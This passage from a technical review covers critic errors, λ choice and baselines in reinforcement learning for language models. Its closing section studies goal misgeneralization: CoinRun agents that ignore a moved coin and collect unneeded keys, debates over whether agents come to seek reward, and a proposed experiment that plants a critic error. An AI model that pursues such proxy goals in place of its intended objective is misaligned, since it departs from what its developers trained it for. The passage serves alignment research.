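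PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, its alignment was worse and its noise was no lower, so GRPO is better by the formula at every batch size. An inaccurate critic may remove only a little of the noise. With 2,000 samples, the gradient's variance seemed only slightly lower with the critic that Ilyas and colleagues tested than with no baseline.

GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose with episode length, from 144 at 5 steps to 1,949 at 25 and 4,032 at 200. If the alignment were 1, a batch of 1,024 episodes would have an expected cosine of 0.94 at 5 steps but 0.45 at 200.

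The noise in a gradient estimate can grow with the number of steps, H. When the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, the simplest estimate is that reward times the sum of ∇ log π over all H steps. Each term in the sum averages to zero given everything before it, so the cross terms average to zero when the sum is squared. If the average squared norm of each term is at most C, the variance is at most CH. In HalfCheetah, the measured variance was close to 2% of this bound at all three episode lengths, so it grew almost in proportion to H.

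The crossover depends on PPO's own noise and alignment as well as on the noise scale. In Pendulum, the noise scale rose only from 447 to 533 between 25 and 200 steps, while the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 256 to 65,536. The policies measured at the two lengths also came from runs with different batch sizes.

These measurements used one training run for each combination of task, length and PPO version. The researchers didn't test the explanation on language models. They measured gradients there only to check how many answers to sample per problem. Language model training also used some data from slightly older policies and an optimizer that rescales the gradient, so the formula applies less directly. The language model results fit the explanation, but other differences between the methods could have contributed.

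### More data for the critic

A larger batch also gives the critic more training data. *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) separates a critic's error into three parts. Sampling error shrinks with more training data, optimization error with more critic updates, and approximation error only with a more expressive network. If any of these errors is present, the paper guarantees only that the policy gets near a point where the gradient is zero. How near depends partly on the size of the critic's error.

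More data can remove the part of the bias caused by too little data. Shan and colleagues trained critics on a frozen policy until they stopped improving, and these critics still had large errors, which suggests that other causes can matter more. The control experiments may understate how much a critic gains from more data, because the critic took one fixed-length step per batch. A larger batch made the direction of that step more accurate but didn't give the critic more steps.

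Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model with PPO on mathematics, science and logic problems and found that the policy and the critic respond differently to batch size. As the batch size B grew from 256 to 2,048 answers, the size of the policy's gradient fell almost in proportion to 1/√B, as expected when noise makes up most of it. Doubling the batch again to 4,096 reduced it by only 10%, rather than the 29% this rule predicts. The critic's gradient stayed almost the same size throughout and varied more. They did not determine what batch size the critic needs.

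### When errors favour one decision

Pham and colleagues also varied the number of samples in the earlier test, where a program decided whether a reward bonus would help the policy. The table shows the share of the program's decisions that were harmful, with and without a shift of the advantage estimates in the bonus's favour.

| Errors in the estimates | 128 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
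| Random only | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Random, plus a shift in the bonus's favour | 47.3% | 49.2% |
| The same shift, with a confidence threshold | 31.5% | 44.1% |

More samples corrected the random errors but not the shift. If about half of the bonuses were harmful, a program that always added the bonus would make harmful decisions about as often as one that used the shifted estimates.

The confidence threshold allowed the bonus only when its estimated benefit was more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. This helped with 128 samples because the standard error was large enough to block the bonus in many cases. With 1,024 samples, the standard error was smaller but the shift was the same size, so more of the wrong estimates passed the threshold. A larger shift against the bonus eliminated harmful decisions only because the program then rejected every bonus, including the helpful ones.

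Bias can also come from estimating the wrong quantity. In a related test, Pham and colleagues had the program predict whether a bonus would help without accounting for how PPO normalizes credit. Raising the sample size from 32 to 2,048 reduced the average estimation error eightfold, but the program still predicted the sign of the bonus's effect correctly only about 51% of the time. When the credits with and without the bonus shared a normalization scale, it was correct 88% of the time at 2,048 samples.

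## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Raising λ towards 1 reduces the bias most directly, because it gives the critic's predictions less weight, but it makes credit noisier. A more accurate critic reduces the bias at any λ below 1, but takes extra computation and memory. Developers can also use the critic only when it predicts well, or drop it and give every step of an answer the same credit.

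### Matching λ to the length of an answer

With γ = 1, a fixed λ of 0.95 gives GAE a horizon of 20 tokens, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. *VAPO* instead sets the policy's λ separately for each answer, according to its length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The horizon, 1/(1 − λ), is then αL, which is the same fraction α of every answer. In a long answer, the final reward's weight in the first token's credit is about

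λᴸ ≈ e^(−1/α)

The final reward's weight in the first token's credit hardly depends on the answer's length. VAPO used α = 0.05, which makes this weight about two in a billion, so the outcome still has almost no direct effect on the credit for the first tokens. The benefit must come from the longer horizon. In a 10,000-token answer, λ rises from 0.95 to 0.998, and the final reward reaches back about 500 tokens instead of 20. A critic error lasting 100 tokens leaves 18% of its size in the credit instead of 99%, though one lasting 2,000 tokens still leaves 98%.

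Without length-adaptive λ, VAPO's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 60% to 45%. Three runs of the full method all scored 60% or 61%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Length-adaptive λ can bias credit even when the critic is exact. With a fixed λ, an exact critic's later TD errors average to zero. The weighted errors may not average to zero when their weights depend on the answer's final length, because length may be related to success.

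Suppose an exact critic predicts 0.5, successful answers have 1,000 tokens and failed ones have 10,000. If the outcome becomes clear 500 tokens later, the TD error is then +0.5 or −0.5. At α = 0.5, its weight is 0.37 in the short answers and 0.90 in the long ones, so its average contribution is −0.13 instead of zero. If the outcome becomes clear after only 10 tokens, the average contribution is close to zero. Training would therefore favour an action that settles the outcome early over an equally good one that settles it late. The size of this effect in real training is unknown.

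### Conflicting results on the best λ

Studies of language models disagree about the best λ for the policy. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic, trained it on complete returns and varied only the policy's λ. All three values below 1 did better than λ = 1. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) found the opposite on a set of competition mathematics problems, where PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1.

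| Study | Model size (parameters) | Values of λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 32 billion | 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 1 | AIME scores of 34.3%, 41.3%, 41.9%, 29.4% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 16 billion, 2.4 billion active | 0.95, 1 | 1 much better |
| *Le Critique* | 4 billion | 0.999888, 1 | 0.999888 better |
| *Start Classifying* | 7 billion | 1 and others | 1 best |
| Qi and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 0.99, 1, length-adaptive | Length-adaptive the best compromise |

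The researchers disagree partly because they tried different values of λ. In an answer of 8,192 tokens, the final reward's weight in the first token's credit is 0.4 at λ = 0.999888 and practically zero at 0.99. By this measure, 0.99 is much closer to 0.95 than to 0.999888. DeepSeek's comparison can't show whether a value just below 1 would have beaten both 0.95 and 1. *Le Critique* points out that a coarse search can easily miss this narrow range.

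The critics also differed. Many PPO implementations use one λ for both the policy's credit and the critic's targets. If DeepSeek did so, raising λ to 1 also removed the critic's own predictions from its targets, which may have made the critic more accurate. Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 throughout, so a lower λ for the policy may have done less harm.

A short experiment can favour a lower λ than a long one. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME peaked early and then fell. With λ = 1, training was slower, but accuracy didn't fall in this way. Small batches also favour a lower λ, because they average out less of the noise at λ = 1.

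*Start Classifying* left out length-adaptive λ because λ = 1 worked best in its setting. Its critic was pretrained, like that of Yuan and colleagues, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why the two groups reached different conclusions.

Other reports show that λ = 1 can work but don't establish that it is best. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO with this setting was stable in Open-Reasoner-Zero and clearly outperformed GRPO on logic puzzles in Logic-RL. In contrast, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* shows stable PPO training with λ below 1 and unstable training with λ = 1. The stable runs used only eight problems and the unstable runs only four, so these results may not hold for ordinary training sets.

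The evidence against λ = 0.95 for long answers is strongest when the critic is poor. With a well-trained critic, the most promising values seem to be between 0.99 and 1, but none of the studies covered here has searched that range finely with different critics and batch sizes.

### Training the critic on better data

VAPO's tests also show how much the critic's training matters. The score fell from 60% to 11% when the critic wasn't pretrained, and to 33% when it learned from GAE-based targets instead of complete returns. VAPO removed seven components in this way, one at a time, and the losses add up to 123 percentage points. The full method was only 55 points better than ordinary PPO, so the components depend on one another, and the individual losses don't measure separate contributions.

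Complete returns are noisier targets than bootstrapped ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that this noise harms a critic's training less than a policy's, so they use λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy.

Pretraining takes extra computation, since the system has to generate answers and train the critic before the policy starts to improve. The amount needed varies. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit on their small set of problems, but trained the critic alone for 15 iterations in their larger experiments. *Le Critique* used 20 updates. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes errors in GAE as its central challenge when training starts without a pretrained critic.

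*Le Critique* suggests pretraining the critic on answers from several policies, which might help it stay accurate as the policy changes. Several training runs could then share one pretrained critic instead of needing a new one for each run.

### Testing one change at a time

Qi and colleagues built Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) by modifying a standard PPO system one change at a time. They tested each change on the small set of already solvable problems described earlier.

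The first change was to PPO's clipping. PPO limits relative changes in probability, so a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before clipping, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. Divergence PPO (DPPO) allows every token the same absolute change. With λ = 1, the training reward collapsed under PPO but stayed stable under DPPO. There is no bootstrapping at λ = 1, so it can't have caused the collapse.

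When the researchers lowered λ to 0.99, training became unstable again. They kept this setting for the next steps to stress-test the critic.

**Limiting predictions to possible rewards.** An ordinary critic's output can be any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1. In the stress test, the critic did predict values outside this range. Qi and colleagues passed its raw output z through a function that keeps the prediction between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

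V̂ = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (½ + arctan(z)/π)

Training became stable, and the reward approached 1. On a larger set of problems, removing the limit slowed training and lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

The limit caps the size of the critic's errors but doesn't make its predictions accurate. In the earlier example of a model that stops reasoning too soon, the critic gave every unfinished state a value of −2, and stopping was wrongly given about 1.6 more credit than continuing. The limit would raise that value to −1, the lowest possible reward, but stopping would still get about 0.6 more credit. The method also requires a known reward range.

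**Using complete returns.** Training the critic on the final reward made policy training faster and more stable, as described earlier. The policy's λ stayed at 0.99.

**Leaving credit unnormalized.** Qi and colleagues object to the common practice of normalizing the credits in each batch. They argue that credits should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance, so that the updates shrink too. Normalization prevents this by scaling small credits back up.

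For example, suppose a model solves every problem 99% of the time and the critic is exact. At λ = 1, successes get +0.01 and failures get −0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalization changes these to +0.1 and −9.9. At a success rate of 50%, the normalized credits would be +1 and −1. A rare failure therefore has about ten times as much influence on an update as a failure did when the model failed half the time.

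Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the average can make a small positive credit negative. This is mainly a problem for individual updates, because a constant that doesn't depend on the action cancels in the average gradient.

Removing normalization gave a similar training reward and better accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The gain was modest in the larger experiment, which the researchers think is because training hadn't fully converged. But without normalization, the size of the credits depends on the scale of the reward, so a new reward may require a new learning rate.

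Giving the critic the reference answer made training faster, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME peaked sooner, which suggests overfitting on this small set. The last change, tested without the reference answer, was length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4. This gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token, far more than in VAPO.

The researchers then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 problems. BPCO outperformed both a critic-based baseline and a method that compares 16 answers to each problem. All the methods used DPPO and the same total number of answers. The critic-based baseline already had complete-return targets and length-adaptive λ, so BPCO's gain over it came from the limit on predictions and the unnormalized credits.

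Two further tests used models with 30 billion parameters. On one model, the critic-based baseline stopped improving on the 2025 AIME after 100 steps, while BPCO did better than the group method. On the other, BPCO and the group method performed about equally well. BPCO needed only one answer per problem, but comparing the methods at the same total number of answers leaves out the computation and memory that the critic requires.

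### When hidden information is safe

A critic is needed only during training, so it can receive what researchers call privileged information, which the policy won't have when deployed. For a mathematics problem, this could be the correct answer. A critic with the answer doesn't have to solve the problem to judge whether a partial solution is on track.

At λ = 1, hidden information z leaves the average gradient unbiased if it is independent of the action being credited, given the state. For a baseline b(s, z), the average over actions and hidden information is then

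E[ b(s, z) ∇ log π(a | s) | s ] = E[ b(s, z) | s ] × E[ ∇ log π(a | s) | s ] = 0

Because the two factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The second average is zero for the same reason as in the proof for an ordinary baseline.

*Le Critique* explains that, under this rule, the critic can receive a fixed reference answer, or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, provided the policy sampled those answers independently. It can't receive later tokens from the answer it is evaluating, that answer's reward, or feedback that arrives after the action, because all of these can depend on the action. In the extreme case, a critic that receives the reward can predict it perfectly, so every action gets zero credit and the policy learns nothing.

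The condition is sufficient when λ = 1, but not necessary. When λ is below 1, it isn't enough to remove the bias, because errors in the critic's later predictions still affect the credit. Giving the critic hidden information then reduces the bias only if it makes those predictions more accurate.

*Le Critique* tested critics with hidden information in four settings, all with λ = 1 and a 4-billion-parameter model. They outperformed ordinary critics in every one:

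- **Reasoning puzzles.** The critic received the correct answer. The researchers tested this with one answer per prompt and with eight.
- **Program reasoning.** The policy had to predict a program's output or find a suitable input. The critic received three other answers and their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average as a baseline, but the critic with the extra information did better than both.
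- **Sudoku.** The critic received the solved grid. This produced the largest gain, probably because an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a single move.

Since λ was 1, these gains came from less noise in the credit, not less bias. The experiments used only two or three random seeds per setting.

A more accurate critic doesn't always lead to a better policy. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on open-ended questions, giving the critic the grading rubric raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy.

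A critic can require substantial extra hardware. In *Le Critique*, the reasoning puzzles with eight answers per prompt took two eight-GPU machines with a group average and four with a critic. Sudoku took four with a group average and six with a critic. The paper compared critics with each other on equal hardware, but its comparisons between critics and the group average used unequal hardware.

### Mixing the critic with a group average

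A group average is a reliable baseline at the start of an answer, while an accurate critic can follow changes within it. *Le Critique* combines them in a method called TETHER:

b = (1 − ρ)B + ρV̂

Here B is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and ρ is the weight on the critic. After each batch, the method finds the ρ that would have minimized the squared error in predicting that batch's rewards. It smooths this estimate over time and uses it for the next batch, because fitting ρ to the current batch would make the baseline depend on the same rewards it is subtracted from.

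If the two baselines have independent errors that average to zero, the best weight on the critic, ρ, is the group average's mean squared error divided by the sum of the two baselines' mean squared errors. For example, if the mean squared error is 0.06 for the group average and 0.04 for the critic, the best ρ is 0.6, and the mixture has a mean squared error of 0.024, lower than either baseline's.

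TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks. Compared with the group average, it did better on reasoning puzzles and formal mathematics, about the same on program reasoning, and worse on Sudoku. The Sudoku result is surprising because TETHER gave the critic more weight there than on any other task. The researchers suggest that poor predictions early in training slowed the policy trained with the ordinary critic, and that TETHER avoided some of this damage by starting from the group average.

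TETHER requires a critic and several answers per prompt. It therefore loses a major advantage of using a critic, which is being able to train with only one answer per prompt.

### Switching the critic on and off

*EVPO* chooses between the two baselines instead of mixing them. It uses the critic when its explained variance is positive and the group average otherwise. With λ = 1 and a single final reward, explained variance can be written as

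EV = (variance of the true values − variance of the critic's errors) / variance of the returns

A positive result means that the critic removes more noise than it adds. However, an error that is the same in every state doesn't affect explained variance, although TETHER's squared error includes it.

Models with 3 or 7 billion parameters were trained on four tasks. The table shows the best success rate on test problems during training.

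| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake, a grid game with random movement | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop, an online shopping task | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

EVPO did best on every task. Each score comes from 16 attempts at only 32 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Among the thresholds tested, from −0.2 to 0.2, zero worked best. A higher threshold led to a collapse later in training, when the policy needed the critic's more detailed credit, while a lower one let a poor critic slow early progress.

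In three of the four tasks, EVPO relied on the critic more as training went on. In FrozenLake, it returned to the group average when progress stalled.

EVPO has to keep training the critic even when the critic isn't in use, so it needs as much memory as PPO. It also chooses the baseline using the same rewards that determine the credit. This breaks the independence condition and can add a small bias, which should shrink as the number of answers per prompt grows. TETHER avoids the problem by using a weight from earlier batches.

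Both methods work at λ = 1, where the critic errors they guard against would add noise but not bootstrapping bias. They help reduce bias indirectly, because less noisy credit makes λ = 1 more practical.

### Training without a critic

Dropping the critic removes its errors and the need to train it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found that most language model research now does this and assigns credit using complete returns. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it takes many answers to distinguish a mistake from its correction.

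Group methods also have to generate several answers to each prompt and wait for the slowest. This is a problem for agents that use tools, because some tasks take much longer than others and a real interaction may happen only once. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore returns to a critic and trains on one attempt per prompt.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also uses one attempt per prompt but has no critic. It subtracts an average reward across different prompts, which doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. In the earlier example, where a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a shared baseline of 0.5 leaves a variance of 0.25 in the credit. Using each problem's own success rate as the baseline would leave only 0.05.

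Another option is to estimate the value of a partial answer by generating several continuations from it, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do in VinePPO, which gives credit to individual steps without a learned critic. With 16 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.125. If the continuations come from the current policy and are independent of the answer being judged, these errors average out and add no bias at any λ.

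The drawback is that the model has to generate much more text. With 16 continuations from each of 20 points spread evenly through an answer, the extra text is about 160 times as long as the answer. Generation already takes the largest share of GPU time in some training systems. In the terminal tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, it took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time.

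## Can a critic's errors shape the goals an agent ends up with?

An inaccurate critic can give a policy habits that it wouldn't otherwise have learned, but no published experiment appears to show an agent pursuing something because its critic overrated it. The question involves three separate claims. The first is that critic errors change which actions training reinforces, which follows from the bonus formula whenever λ is below 1. The second is that the policy keeps the resulting habits after the critic becomes accurate or training ends. The third and strongest is that the policy comes to pursue whatever the critic overrated, even in situations that didn't occur in training.

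Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to tell a goal from a habit by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it seeks some reward or that it follows a policy with no goal. They tested this in a small grid, on policies that had learned to reach a fixed square. One policy kept going to that square after the target had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, but the principle that an agent with a goal can find a new route to the same thing still applies.

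### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward in policy gradient methods reinforces the computations that led to it, and that agents don't automatically come to want reward itself. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations behind that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If none of them concerned the button, the update gives the robot no reason to seek the button. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for reward must produce agents that seek reward. If the rewarded target is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

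The writer Gwern objects that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target, as described in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner's argument mainly concerned methods like PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment. In 2025, Turner added that language models have already learned about reward during pretraining, so later training could reinforce reasoning about reward if it occurs.

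PPO multiplies each update by the estimated advantage, so Turner's reasoning applies to the critic's estimates as well as to the reward. In a 1,000-token answer with λ = 0.95, the critic almost entirely determines which early computations training strengthens. But the policy doesn't receive the critic's predictions as input, so it is unlikely to seek high predictions for their own sake. If a critic error did produce a goal, the policy would more likely pursue something it can detect in the overrated states, such as a place or a phrase.

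### Does the update equation cause mode collapse?

A related dispute is about mode collapse, in which a policy puts almost all its probability on one or a few outputs. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn (2023) attribute it to the advantage formula. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The critic's estimate starts at zero and changes to the latest reward after each episode. The update adds the credit to the chosen word's logit, the score that determines its probability.

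Their alternative, the action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts the predicted value of the chosen action instead of the value of the state:

r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)

| Episode | Word | Ordinary credit | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | ACTDE credit | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 73% | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 82% | +0.5 | 62% |
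| 3 | party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

Ordinary credit raises the probability of "wedding" every time the model switches between the words, so that probability approaches 100%. With ACTDE, the credit falls to zero once the critic has learned the reward for each word, and the policy stops changing.

The fluctuating critic isn't what causes the collapse, because an exact critic gives the same result. If the policy chooses "wedding" with probability p, the true value is 0.5 + 0.5p. "Wedding" then gets a credit of 0.5(1 − p) and "party" gets −0.5p. On average, the gap between their logits grows in each episode by

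p × 0.5(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.5p = p(1 − p)

This is always positive, so the policy still approaches 100% "wedding". The fluctuating critic gives the same average growth when p changes slowly, because the latest reward is then an unbiased estimate of the true value. This agrees with the convergence result from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* described earlier. When one action is better, always choosing it maximizes expected reward.

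ACTDE, in contrast, can make the critic's early errors permanent. If the critic corrects a fraction α of its error each time, the credits for an action add up to

(Q − Q̂₀) / α

where Q̂₀ is the critic's first estimate. In the example, α = 1 and both estimates start at zero, so "wedding" gets 1 in total and "party" gets 0.5. If the critic had first valued "party" at −0.5, both words would get 1, and the policy would settle at 50% for each despite their different rewards. The total also depends on how fast the critic learns. At α = 0.1, with both estimates starting at zero, "wedding" would end at 99%.

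Turner and Einhorn also trained a tiny transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. With ACTDE, the model alternated at first and then drifted towards a mixture of strategies over 10,000 epochs. The results varied between trials, but Turner and Einhorn lean towards thinking that the policy was drifting towards uniform probabilities, which would mean it was losing what it had learned from the reward.

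In the replies to Turner and Einhorn, one commenter blamed the critic's fixed learning rate for the fluctuation and poor exploration for the collapse. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a fixed learning rate, so the fluctuation did cause the collapse in the example. The calculation above supports the commenter's explanation of the fluctuation but shows that the collapse doesn't require poor exploration. In another reply, a commenter noted that an earlier method with an action-dependent baseline included a correction term to cancel the bias, because it was meant to reduce variance without changing the best policy.

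A third commenter gave a case where collapse is desirable. One action shelves a box correctly, for a reward of +0.1, and the other may injure a coworker, for a reward of −10. If ACTDE started from equal probabilities and settled as in the word example, the policy would choose the harmful action about once in every 24,000 choices.

Two papers trace mode collapse to the training objective, and neither explanation requires errors in the critic. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected return can itself drive a policy onto a few of many comparable solutions. Developers often add a penalty, called KL regularization, for moving too far from a reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that when this penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward, the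 objective itself tends to favour a concentrated distribution.

### What policies and critics learn

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game. In training, a coin worth 10 reward always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin for testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic also gave much higher values near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible.

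But the policy's error differed from the critic's. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The agent ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had learned to seek the place where the critic's prediction was highest, it would have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

This result is evidence that a policy doesn't simply copy what its critic values, but it doesn't test the effect of critic errors during training. High values near the wall were correct in training because the coin was always there. The critic's mistakes appeared only in test levels, where they couldn't affect the policy's credit. Even an exact critic would not have favoured "reach the coin" over "reach the end" during training.

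Correct credit can even favour a proxy, as another of their tasks suggests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. If an agent in training reliably uses every key it finds, an exact critic assigns the credit to finding the key and none to opening the chest, because the value estimate already includes the chest's reward once the agent has the key.

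More varied training reduced the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

A wrong critic could weaken this correction. Suppose the agent is next to a coin in the middle of a level. It can take the coin for a reward of 10, or walk past it, with no way back, to the end of the level, which is 50 steps away and has no reward. If the critic predicts a return of 9 at every step until the end, walking past gets 8.3 in undeserved credit at γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Taking the coin still gets more credit, but its lead falls from 10 to 1.7.

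In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had earlier found real critic errors in the same game. They looked for steps with unusual GAE values and traced the critic's predictions to parts of the image. In one case, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a curved shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

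Each error lasted one step and didn't affect the agent's behaviour. With the settings used (γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95), such errors would change the credit for the action leading into the state by only about +0.0015 and −0.0045.

The policy and the critic in that study shared a network. Sharing gives critic errors another way to affect the policy, even at λ = 1, because training the critic changes features that the policy also uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

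Separate networks remove this route. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy and critic with separate networks learn to extract different information. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The policy only needs to know whether the current part is defective. The critic needs to know how many parts remain, which isn't enough to decide whether to accept or reject the current one.

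When only the critic's training objective changed, the value information in the policy's network often changed in the same direction, though by less. The critic's credit might have led the policy into situations that contained more of this information, or the policy might have become better at extracting it. With PPO, the situations usually changed, but the share of available value information that the policy extracted did not change significantly.

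So the critic influenced where the agent went, which generally made performance worse, but by this measure it didn't influence how the policy processed its observations. The researchers didn't insert a known error into the critic or test for goals.

### Do habits outlast the error?

A trained policy chooses actions without the critic, so it keeps whatever habits it has when training ends. If training continues with an accurate critic, a simple policy can unlearn habits caused by the critic's errors. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of two actions, and a critic error makes the worse action's credit 0.1 higher than the better action's. After 1,000 expected updates with a step size of 1, the probability of the better action falls from 50% to about 1%. If the critic then becomes exact and the better action's true lead is 0.1, another 1,000 updates bring the probability back to 50%.

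The policy can take longer to recover from the critic's errors if it rarely tries the better action, and accurate credit won't remove a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

Wrong training targets can also have lasting effects on a neural network that don't show up in its training performance. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with image classification in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a wrong label on every training image, as a stand-in for the consistent bias of a learned critic, and corrected a fixed number after each pass through the data until all were correct after 1,000 passes. After another 1,500 passes with correct labels, the network's accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but its accuracy on new images was significantly lower than that of a network trained on correct labels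 throughout.

They suggest that a network reuses features it learned early if those features are useful enough. In a follow-up test, early features that allowed about 30% accuracy on the correct task did little lasting harm, while those that allowed about 60% led to a marked drop in final accuracy. A fresh network recovered the lost accuracy just by learning to copy the old network's predictions on the training images.

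Repeating this transfer to a fresh network during PPO training also improved results in several games. In Climber, it raised scores on new levels but not on training levels. But the transfer reduces the effects of every change in the training data, so the gain can't be attributed only to reducing the effects of critic errors. The wrong image labels were also random and didn't consistently favour any feature. The image experiment therefore shows that an error can harm generalization even after it is corrected, but not that it can leave behind a goal.

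### Critic errors and reward errors

Reward errors are a more likely source of lasting unwanted goals, because making the critic accurate doesn't remove them.

| Change in training | Bias from a wrong reward | Bias from a wrong critic |
|---|---|---|
| The critic becomes exact | Remains | Disappears |
| λ = 1 with complete episodes | Remains | Disappears |
| Larger batches | Remains | Remains unless the critic improves |
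| More steps in the affected states, γ = 1 | Keeps growing | Approaches a limit |

In the earlier example of a critic error that halves every 50 updates, training favoured the worse action for about 68 updates. In the two-action model above, the policy would be back where it started by about update 166. If an equally large bias came from the reward, training would favour the worse action indefinitely.

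A temporary critic error could have a more lasting effect when the reward doesn't distinguish between two goals. In the original CoinRun training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. If an early critic error had favoured one of these goals, later training would have done little to reverse the preference.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could add a known error to the critic, remove it and then test the policy in new settings. For example, an agent could learn to reach an exit through rooms whose colours and positions change from level to level. For the first part of training, the researchers would add 0.3 to the critic's prediction in every blue room. They would do this outside the critic's network, so that training the critic couldn't correct the error. The policy and critic would be separate networks.

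At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a detour through 20 blue states would gain 0.19 in credit. In some runs the detour would cost nothing, and in others it would cost 0.1. Three other groups would help to isolate the cause:

- One would have the same planted error but use λ = 1, where the error adds noise but no bias to the average gradient.
- One would have an equally strong error in the reward.
- One would have no planted error but would start some episodes in blue rooms, so that it saw them about as often.

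Once the agents had learned the detour, the researchers would remove the planted errors and continue training with an accurate critic. They would then stop training and test the agents on new layouts, where reaching a blue room required a longer detour along an unfamiliar route.

If the agents trained with the critic error at λ = 0.95 sought out blue rooms and those in the λ = 1 and no-error groups didn't, that would be strong evidence that biased credit had given them a goal. If they just repeated turns that had once led to blue rooms, they would have kept only a habit. If they behaved like the agents trained without an error, the later training would have erased the effect.
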